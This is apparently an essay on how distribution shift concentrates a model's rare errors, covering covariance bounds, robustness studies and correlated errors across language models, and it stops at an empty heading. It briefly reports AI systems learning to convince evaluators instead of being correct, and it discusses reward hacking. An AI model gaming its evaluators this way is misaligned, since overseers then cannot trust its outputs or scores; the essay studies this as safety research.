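# How distribution shift concentrates a learner's rare errors in deployment

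## Random learner errors, biased evaluators and the question of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. A model that makes few mistakes in testing can make many after a shift, and they may all be of the same kind. Testing reveals little of this risk because test data usually come from the same source as the training data.

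Many current systems learn from scores. Developers describe the behaviour they want in a specification, then turn it into an evaluator. The evaluator may be a group of human raters, a written test, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts the scores raters would give. An optimization procedure then adjusts the learner, the model in training, until its outputs score well. The developers then test the learner on held-out data, which are examples they did not use in training. These normally follow the training distribution, P, which gives the probability of each input during training. The deployment distribution, Q, gives the probabilities in use. The held-out error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in use when P and Q are the same, but nothing in this process ensures that they are.

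### Learner errors and evaluator bias

A learner error is an output that the evaluator, applied correctly, would reject. For example, a dictation program writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen". Anyone who checks the transcript against the recording will mark it wrong, so the standard is sound and the program failed to meet it.

Evaluator bias is a repeatable gap between what the evaluator accepts and what its designers want. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between the AI alignment writers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, gives the example of a day at a theme park. Visitors spend perhaps 95% of the day in queues, but queues make up perhaps 30% of what they remember. A recommendation system trained on ratings that visitors give the next morning would send people to theme parks too often, even though it made no learner errors and predicted the ratings correctly.

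The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at finding correct ones.

### The claimed difference in kind

A learner's errors and an evaluator's errors may not differ in kind, because distribution shift can concentrate a learner's rare errors in deployment. A learner's errors seem to be scattered at random, to partly cancel out, and to shrink as models improve, whereas an evaluator's errors seem to be regular, so that a strong optimizer finds them.

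Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, supply a precise version of the first half. They observe that AI models often fail in ways that seem random, and they measure this by putting the same question to a fixed model many times. They then split its error in two:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. In one experiment, researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, and bias did not change. As a hypothetical example, if a model's error is 0.10, with 0.08 from variance and 0.02 from squared bias, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error to 0.03, but no amount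 of averaging can bring the total below 0.02.

Hägele and colleagues then divide the bias itself:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

Bias(mesa) is the model's average departure from the training objective, and Bias(spec) is the objective's departure from what the designers intended. Hägele and colleagues thought Bias(spec) was negligible in their own tasks. Where an objective is badly specified, they worry that Bias(spec) will dominate, because variance and Bias(mesa) both go to zero as models become more capable. Those two terms are the learner's errors, while Bias(spec), which remains, is the evaluator's. They conclude that research on misspecified goals and on reward hacking (scoring well by an unintended shortcut) becomes relatively more important.

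Even on this account, the learner's errors are not all noise, because it has a bias term of its own. The measurements also cover only particular sets of questions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post from February 2026, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, which the post argues is no reassurance that the model will not coherently work against its users' interests. That objection seems right, because the share of variance describes the mix of errors on the questions the researchers asked, and other questions could bring out a different mix.

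A standard source for the second half of the contrast is *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the raters' mistakes, so the more faithfully a system learns from feedback, the more reliably it gives high scores to the cases that produce those mistakes. A system that maximizes the scores will then seek out those cases. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximizing human ratings would kill the raters, which is a far stronger claim than the contrast needs.

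In their dialogue, Tyre asked Wentworth why a reward model that is "a little off" should be so dangerous. Wentworth replied that "bias" is a misleading word here. In Wentworth's view, an approximation that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, and the danger comes from regions where ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. As a counterexample, Tyre described trying at age 20 to maximize the number of pages read per day and drifting towards lighter books. That looks like an ordinary imperfect measure, with no strange region involved. Still, Tyre granted that the dangerous case is a model that veers from the truth in some region because too few data points constrain it there.

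This concession matters for the contrast because it describes a learner. A reward model is trained on a finite set of ratings, and where the ratings are sparse it can go badly wrong for the same reason as any other trained network. If evaluators are dangerous because their errors cluster in certain regions, the question is whether learners' errors cluster too. Yudkowsky does not treat learners' errors as harmless noise. Other items in *AGI Ruin* warn that alignment learned in safe conditions would have to carry over a large shift to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky also argues that even hard training on an exact objective does not produce a system that keeps pursuing that objective when the environment changes.

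### Rare in training, common in use

A low error rate in testing is an average over the test distribution P. Inputs that are rare under P can be common under the deployment distribution Q. If a learner's mistakes happen to fall on such inputs, they will occur rarely in testing but often in deployment.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the process goes wrong. The objective may be wrong, so that even perfect learning with infinite data leads to harm. The objective may be correct but impractical to check often. Or the system may learn a correct objective badly because its data are insufficient or poorly chosen. The paper puts distribution shift in this third category and formalizes it as a model that developers train on one distribution and deploy on another, with plenty of labelled data from the first and little or none from the second.

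The learner errors that Amodei and colleagues describe look more systematic than random. A speech system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers, which some of the researchers had seen happen. Their other examples are hypothetical but similar. A cleaning robot that found harsh materials useful on factory floors uses them in an office, or tries to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one before, and presumably would do the same to every pet. Confidence makes such errors worse, because nobody has a reason to check a case when a medical classifier is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis. The researchers therefore wanted a model to perform well often after a shift and to detect when it is performing badly.

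John Wentworth (2020) argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that when a system fails to generalize from training to deployment, the fault always lies with the objective rather than the learner, provided the optimizer has done its job. "Outer alignment" means that the training objective is a good stand-in for what the designers want, while "inner alignment" concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. He reasoned that if the objective is a good stand-in, every system that does well in training must also do well in deployment, so a single system that does well in training and badly in deployment shows that the stand-in was poor. One illustration is a virus that evolved in the rodents of a Pacific island and spreads badly on the mainland. The virus has no goals that could have gone wrong, and it failed to spread well because reproducing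 on the island was a different target from reproducing on the mainland.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that training conditions are never identical to deployment conditions, so this definition turns practically every problem in deployment into a fault of the objective. Wentworth answered that the two need not be identical, but the training procedure has to produce systems that withstand the shifts people care about. He added that even unlimited training data do not make P equal to Q. A system can earn a high reward in training and still do damage in deployment, because it misbehaves on an input that is rare in training but more common in deployment. Evan Hubinger, who had helped to introduce the distinction between inner and outer alignment, replied that his own definition concerns only the objective, evaluated on all data, including deployment data. Under that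 definition, training can produce a flawed model even when the objective is faultless.

The argument was settled mostly by agreeing on terms. In an update to the post, Wentworth accepted that the others' definitions divide the subject reasonably well, and restated the claim to say that a good objective, no generalization error and full optimization together give an aligned system. Generalization error is therefore a separate condition, however one classifies it.

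There is a decent reason to attribute misbehaviour under shift to the learner rather than the evaluator. Ngo points out in *Outer vs inner misalignment* that no further training happens in the test environment, so the scores an evaluator would have given there cannot have caused the misbehaviour. The causes are the rewards the model received in training and its inductive biases, meaning whatever leads a learning procedure to one solution over others that fit the same data. If the training rewards were correct, the inductive biases are the remaining cause. The definition of learner error given above fits this reasoning. It counts the dictation program's mistakes on noisy speech as learner errors because a rater who heard the recording would reject them. The definition is harder to apply where nobody can tell what the evaluator would have accepted, as may happen in situations very unlike any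 it has scored.

However the fault is classified, a better evaluator does not remove it, because even a perfect one has no effect on cases it never sees. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies heavily on accurate oversight, with methods that should keep working when AI systems become more capable than their human overseers. But it lists as a remaining challenge that developers can provide this oversight only for actions that occur within the training distribution.

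### Two models with the same test score

Two hypothetical models, S and C, illustrate the objection. Each errs on 0.1% of training inputs. S's errors are scattered, so it fails on 0.1% of every kind of request, while C's are clustered in one kind of request that makes up 0.1% of training inputs. C fails on every request of that kind and on nothing else.

An ordinary test cannot tell the models apart. On 1,000 held-out requests from P, each model makes one error on average and has about a 37% chance of making none. On 100,000 requests, each makes about 100 errors. Only someone who sorted the errors by kind of request would notice that C's are all alike, and that requires knowing which kinds to sort by. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes how a model can end up in C's position in practice. Inputs in real operation often follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few common states and many rare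 but valid ones, and a finite training set contains little or nothing from much of the tail. A model can therefore have high benchmark accuracy and still be unreliable on a substantial part of the inputs it will receive.

Suppose each of S's answers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Then a majority vote over three answers is wrong about three times in a million. Voting doesn't help C, because it gets every request of its bad kind wrong all three times. If distribution shift made the bad kind half of all requests in deployment, C would fail half the time and S would still fail on 0.1%.

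So a learner's errors can look random in testing without being random. Whether they are as worrying as an evaluator's bias depends on whether distribution shift gives them the three properties that optimization is supposed to give that bias.

- Concentration is a rise in the error rate because deployment favours the inputs on which the learner errs. C is open to it and S is not. With a flawed evaluator, the optimizer does the favouring, since it searches for outputs that the evaluator overrates.
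- Direction is a matter of whether errors push outcomes the same way. A dictation program that confuses "fifteen" and "fifty" equally often in both directions leaves the total of a long column of figures roughly right, while one that only ever writes "fifty" inflates it. C's errors are frequent on its bad kind of request, but nothing in the example settles which way they push.
- Compounding is the process by which one error makes later errors more likely. S and C answer separate requests, so neither can show it. An agent that opens the wrong file at the start of a long task, and takes every later step on the strength of what it found there, can.

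## How a change in inputs raises a small error rate

How much a shift concentrates errors depends on how much more common each input becomes and whether the learner gets that input wrong. The density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), compares how common input x is in deployment (Q) and in training (P). If w(x) is 5, x is five times as common in deployment. The error indicator, e(x), is 1 when the learner gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

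The error rate in deployment is the sum of Q(x)·e(x) over all inputs. Because Q(x) = P(x)·w(x), the same sum is an average over the training distribution:

Error under Q = E_P[w·e]

Here E_P stands for the average over P. The deployment error rate is thus the error rate under P with every error counted w times. The density ratio itself averages exactly 1 over P, since the sum of P(x)·w(x) is the sum of Q(x), and probabilities add up to 1. The error rate under P, which is E_P[e], therefore equals E_P[w]·E_P[e], and subtracting it gives

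Error under Q − Error under P = E_P[w·e] − E_P[w]·E_P[e] = Cov_P(w, e)

The right-hand side is the covariance of w and e, which is positive when w and e tend to be high on the same inputs and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. So a shift raises the error rate only when the inputs that become more common are, on balance, ones the learner gets wrong more often than average. If the learner does better than average on those inputs, the error rate falls, however large the shift. The derivation assumes that every input in deployment had some chance of occurring in training, and that the correct output for each input stays the same.

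The covariance need not be positive. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, model a shift as many small, random changes in how common different inputs are, like those that might arise between two research teams following the same protocol. They prove that in large samples the change in any average is centred on zero, with a variance equal to the strength of the shift times the variance of the quantity averaged. An error rate is an average of e, so such a shift would lower it about as often as raise it. The changes would also be small. For example, if a shift independently reweights 10,000 equally likely groups of inputs by random factors whose standard deviation equals their mean, an error rate of 0.1% would typically move by about 0.03 percentage points.

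*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score, based on how much it shows features associated with other classes in training. An example is a sea background, common in pictures of ships, behind some other object. Error rates rose with the score, and the shifted datasets contained more high-scoring images than the ordinary test set did. The paper identifies this as a major source of the drop in accuracy. It is a positive covariance between w and e, measured on real data. It doesn't explain why learners so often get unfamiliar inputs wrong, which depends on how they generalize. The learner's own actions can also change Q, as when an agent's mistake takes it somewhere it never went in training.

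### Models S and C after the shift

Suppose the rare kind of request, on which model C always fails, rises from 0.1% to 30% of inputs, while the mix of requests within each kind stays the same.

| Inputs | Share in training | Share in deployment | w | S's error rate | C's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare kind | 0.1% | 30% | 300 | 0.1% | 100% |
| All others | 99.9% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0% |

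S errs on 0.1% of each kind of input, so its error rate stays at 0.1% however their proportions change. The inputs that C gets wrong become 300 times as common, so its error rate rises from 0.1% to 30%.

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested real models under a milder version of this shift. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models on data with 90% of images from a majority group and 10% from a minority, then tested them on an even split. In some datasets, the majority group fit a misleading pattern, such as cats photographed indoors and dogs outdoors. The arithmetic is the same as for C, with w equal to 5 for the minority. A hypothetical model that is 98% accurate on the majority and 60% on the minority would score 94.2% on training-like data and 79% on the even split.

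### How large the rise can be

Two standard bounds apply when someone knows the size of the shift but not where the errors lie. If w never exceeds some maximum, w_max, then no error counts more than w_max times, and

Error under Q ≤ w_max × Error under P

In the example w_max is 300, so the bound is 300 × 0.1% = 30%, which C reaches.

The second bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w under P is the chi-square divergence, χ², a common measure of how far Q lies from P. Since e is always 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate under P. Hence

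Error under Q − p ≤ √(χ² · p(1 − p))

For the shift above, χ² is 0.001 × (300 − 1)² + 0.999 × (0.7007 − 1)², or about 89.5. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.000999 and taking the square root gives a maximum rise of 0.299, or 29.9 percentage points. C also meets this bound exactly, because w is 300 wherever C errs and 0.7007 everywhere else, which makes the correlation between w and e equal to 1. The bound for S is the same, because p and the shift are the same, but its correlation is 0 and its error rate does not rise. A bound that uses only p and the size of the shift therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

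The bounds are useful in different situations. If developers cut p from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the first bound limits the error rate after this shift to 0.3%, while the second allows about 3%. The second is tighter when w is very large on a very small share of inputs. If one kind of request goes from one in a billion to one in 100,000 and everything else stays nearly the same, w for that request is 10,000. With p at 0.1%, the first bound is then 1,000%, too high to limit the error rate, while the second limits the rise to about one percentage point.

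Neither bound limits the error rate when Q contains inputs that are absent from P, because the density ratio then divides by zero and both w_max and χ² are infinite. Suppose 30% of deployment requests are of a kind never seen in training. Errors on them contribute nothing to p, so a model that makes no errors under P may fail on all of them or on none. The only general limit left is that the error rate cannot rise by more than the share of probability that has moved from some inputs to others, called the total variation distance. Here that share is 30%, so the limit still allows the model to get every new request wrong.

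### What a random test sample misses

On 3,000 random inputs from P, a tester can expect about three failures from either S or C, and has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. Three failures are enough to tell the models apart if the tester sorts them by kind of request. All three would be of the rare kind for C, but the chance of that for S is one in a billion. The tester could confirm which model it is with a hundred more requests of the rare kind, because C would fail all of them and S would most likely pass them all. Estimating the rate of failures too rare to sample takes other methods.

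Finding the right kinds to sort by is hard in current models, whose errors cluster less neatly than C's. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, with each model answering each question six times. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 58% include an image. Mistakes in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort improved its score for getting whole families right every time by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by 3 points on vision tasks.

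Errors cluster more sharply on single questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. When it had four attempts at each question and any success counted, its score rose only to 97.9%, so nearly all its errors were on questions it repeatedly got wrong. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed attempts, while the other three had 11 in total.

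Within a single model, however, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions, and the model solved the other three on every attempt. So the clusters are narrower than the kinds of question the researchers had defined, and a tester who sorted failures by those kinds would miss much of the pattern. Human intuition about difficulty would not help much either, because people were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, the reverse of the models' order.

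These figures do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a few earlier models had got it wrong at least once. They applied the same rule to the variants. Their Q therefore favours inputs on which e was 1 for older models. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the questions were not selected using those models' errors, but the share of errors due to vision still depends on which questions the researchers chose to write and keep.

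### Accuracy on the line

C is a worst case because it fails on exactly the kind of request that becomes more common. The best-known evidence on whether real models come close to this is reassuring. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

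The line appears after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 99% to 99.9% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 78%. Miller and colleagues found an R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, of 0.995 for a re-creation of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

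The distance bounds of classical theory do not predict a linear relationship between models' scores under P and Q. They allow two models with the same score under P to have very different scores under Q when the shift is large. If the linear relationship holds, models with the same score under P have nearly the same score under Q, which rules out a pair like S and C.

Accuracy still fell by a predictable amount, since the lines lay below the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal. Miller and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simple model in which two classes of data form bell-shaped clouds, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to the direction a classifier relies on. The probit of the shifted accuracy is then roughly a constant times the probit of the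 original accuracy. With the constant of 0.7 that they used in a simulation, a model that is 99.9% accurate before the shift is about 98.5% accurate afterwards. Its error rate rises fifteenfold, compared with 300-fold for C. The result depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifier, so it fails if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction.

A good linear fit also doesn't imply that errors are scattered, because models trained on the same data may share blind spots. If many models like C were weak on the same rare kind of request, but to different degrees, each one's error rate under Q would be 300 times its error rate under P. The fit would be perfect even though the increase in errors would be disastrous. Kelly and colleagues' models failed some questions in common, so shared blind spots are more than a theoretical possibility.

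Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear fit, to an R² of 0.44, but noise with the same statistical structure as the images restored it to 0.93. For photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on a large general image collection followed a different line from the rest, and one way of splitting that dataset gave no regular line. Camelyon17 matters most here because it is a practical task with no attacker, and models with similar test accuracy on familiar hospitals still differed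 by up to 45 points on a new one.

### Later tests of the pattern

A follow-up paper, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), offers a way to tell when the line will hold. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no correct labels. Where accuracy followed a tight line, agreement followed one with the same slope and intercept. Agreement was irregular on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, as accuracy was. A developer with unlabelled deployment data could therefore get some warning that accuracy may not follow the line. But Liang and colleagues found that such predictions are systematically too optimistic when the training data contain misleading correlations.

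When they plotted accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority, they also found that the models lay along a crescent rather than a straight line, and that stronger misleading correlations made it more curved. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported such reversals on several datasets and pointed out that researchers who choose models by their ordinary test score will miss the ones that do best after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training labels combined with nuisance features, meaning parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause a reversal. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear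 classifiers after the shift under these conditions.

The most direct challenge is that the line may be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They used some models to find the subsets and others to check them. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total. Certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, were more common in that subset. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images misclassified most often, so hard cases alone don't explain the effect.

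A subset found by searching may not resemble any real deployment. This objection carries some weight for PACS, a set of drawings and photographs where the search found a reversal in only 6% of the images, but little for the X-rays. The reversals also disappeared when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these tasks. They do not take this as evidence of robustness, because such models may have already been trained on all of the images, or on none of them.

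Models that perform better before a shift usually perform better after it too. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this as normal and statistically removes the effect before comparing shifted tests with one another. This trend is good evidence that natural shifts are rarely as bad as the bounds allow. It is a much weaker safeguard, because it describes averages over test sets that researchers have already collected and labelled, and a deployment that favours one part of such a set can follow a different trend.

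### Shared structure in place of a small shift

The bounds are pessimistic because they compare raw inputs. A photograph taken at night may share almost no pixel values with any training image and still show a recognizable dog. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, therefore drop the requirement that Q be close to P. They assume instead that some feature map, a rule for summarizing inputs, connects the two distributions. The map must keep everything the learner needs to classify the training data and place each deployment input near some training input, and neighbours must have the same correct label. The 2024 version of the paper proves that a learner that knows such a map can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate in deployment from enough training data alone, even if P and Q have no raw inputs in common.

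The difficulty is finding the map. In the paper's illustration, inputs are points on a plane and there are two candidate maps, one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate and one that keeps only the vertical. If only one of them classifies the training data well, the learner can identify the right map from those data alone. If both do, unlabelled deployment data may help, because the wrong map may put the new points far from the old ones. If both maps put the new points near the old ones but imply different labels, only labelled examples from deployment can show which map is right. The 2026 paper shows that the shared structure can greatly reduce the number of labelled deployment examples needed, and gives bounds for linear maps and neural networks.

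Without such examples, the guarantee can fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if some map works on the training data but not in deployment, then any learner that succeeds using training data alone will fail on a nearly identical problem. On that problem, with a probability of at least one in four, its error rate exceeds the best possible one by more than 25 percentage points, and more training data does not reliably prevent this. A learner can use data from P to check whether a map preserves what it needs for the training task, but the other two conditions involve Q, so no held-out test on P can check them.

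## In what sense learner errors are random

How much a distribution shift raises a model's error rate depends on which inputs the model gets wrong. People who call learner errors random often mean instead that a second training run would produce a model with different mistakes, that a different kind of model would make different mistakes, that failing one part of a task is independent of failing the others, or that the same model would answer differently if asked again.

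| What varies | What stays fixed | Errors are random in this sense if |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Training method, data and test inputs | a network that gets one input wrong is no more likely than usual to get another wrong |
| The model | The questions | two models that are both wrong agree no more often than chance |
| The part of the task | The model | failing one part does not make failing another more likely |
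| The attempt | The model and the question | the model's answers are right on average, so its errors cancel |

Errors can be random in one of these senses but not in another. They can also be random in several senses and still cluster in a few kinds of input, as model C's errors do.

### Between training runs

Neural network training is random in its starting weights, the order of the training examples and the small changes that many training programs make to images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the effect of this randomness by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed between runs. At the longest, 64 passes over the data, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly on average, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage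 points.

The lucky networks were not really better. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and found that the top quarter of networks on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. To explain this, Jordan proposed that training makes independent errors. Let err_i be 1 if a network gets test image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Errors are independent if, for every pair of images i and j,

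Cov(err_i, err_j) = 0

where the covariance is over training runs. In other words, knowing that a network got image i wrong does not help to predict whether it got image j wrong.

For one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would classify both correctly. 21.83% did, a difference that chance can easily explain. Of the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

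Independence also predicts how much test accuracy should vary between runs. Each image acts like a coin with its own bias, and the error rate is the average of all the flips:

Variance of the test error rate = (1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Here n is the number of images and ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong. For fully trained networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The formula fails for networks trained for only four passes over the data. It gives 0.22 points, but the observed value is 0.56, so some networks really are better than others after short training. Jordan estimates that the accuracy of fully trained networks would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images from the same source.

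This is strong evidence that one full training run is about as good as another on the training distribution. Jordan names two exceptions, one of which is unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times on a small dataset, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested them on five sets of images. The standard deviations below are estimates for an unlimited supply of each kind of image, so they exclude chance variation from the limited size of the test sets.

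| Test images | Standard deviation between runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of that set | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set of sketches | 0.257 |

Jordan proves that the square of each figure equals the average covariance between a network's errors on two randomly chosen images. The larger figures for shifted images therefore mean that if a network gets one sketch wrong, it is slightly more likely to get others wrong, whereas its errors on familiar images are nearly independent.

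The effect on ImageNet is small. If accuracies follow a bell curve, about 95% of the networks would score within half a point of the average on sketches, though 50 runs would be expected to include two more than a full point apart. The effect is also specific to the kind of image. Networks that did unusually well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). The strongest link was between the two sets that contain many sketches (R² = 0.14). Jordan did not know why shift has this effect. One possible explanation is underspecification, in which many models fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

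### Between models

Jordan's test compares two images within one network. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two different models make the same mistake on the same question. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covers 349 language models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions.

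When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Two models with no publicly known connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

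Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than they would by picking at random, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models could choose the same plausible wrong option without sharing any particular flaw. Their errors would still not be random in the sense that matters for voting, since adding more models would only add votes for that option.

More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, while sharing a company was associated with 2.2 points more. The analysis does not establish the cause. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging, and cite research that found similar internal representations in different models.

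A simpler explanation may account for part of it. Weak models get many easy questions wrong in various ways, whereas a strong model's remaining errors are more likely to involve a very tempting option or a mistake in the answer key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 hard questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and on the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied widely.

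Later work on numerical answers suggests that faulty answer keys are not the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

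In the same paper, researchers drew two estimates from one model and subtracted the model's average for that question. The remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average errors of two different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Each model's estimates scattered at random around its own average, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. So averaging many answers from one model removes the scatter but leaves an error that other models largely share.

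Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder.

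Majority voting helps less when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to that option.

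Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

Shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If errors with rates p₁ and p₂ were independent, they would coincide on a fraction p₁p₂ of false claims. Any overlap beyond that comes from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, for example, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of false claims, while the largest possible overlap is 5%.

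Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared error was slightly higher across families than within them. Accuracy made more difference than pairing across families. The classifiers jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own text answers at matched acceptance rates, and nearly all of the improvement came from fewer errors rather than less correlated ones.

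Developers often use one model to score another, so an error that the learner and its judge share becomes an evaluator bias. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts any wrong answer that it would have given too.

Models can miss the same questions without sharing a blind spot for a whole subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little structure remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every rotated order. This fits Kelly and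 colleagues' finding that failing one question only weakly predicts failing its close variants. Clusters as broad as model C's are therefore hard to find on such benchmarks, although a benchmark can only reveal clusters in the subjects it covers.

### Between parts of a task

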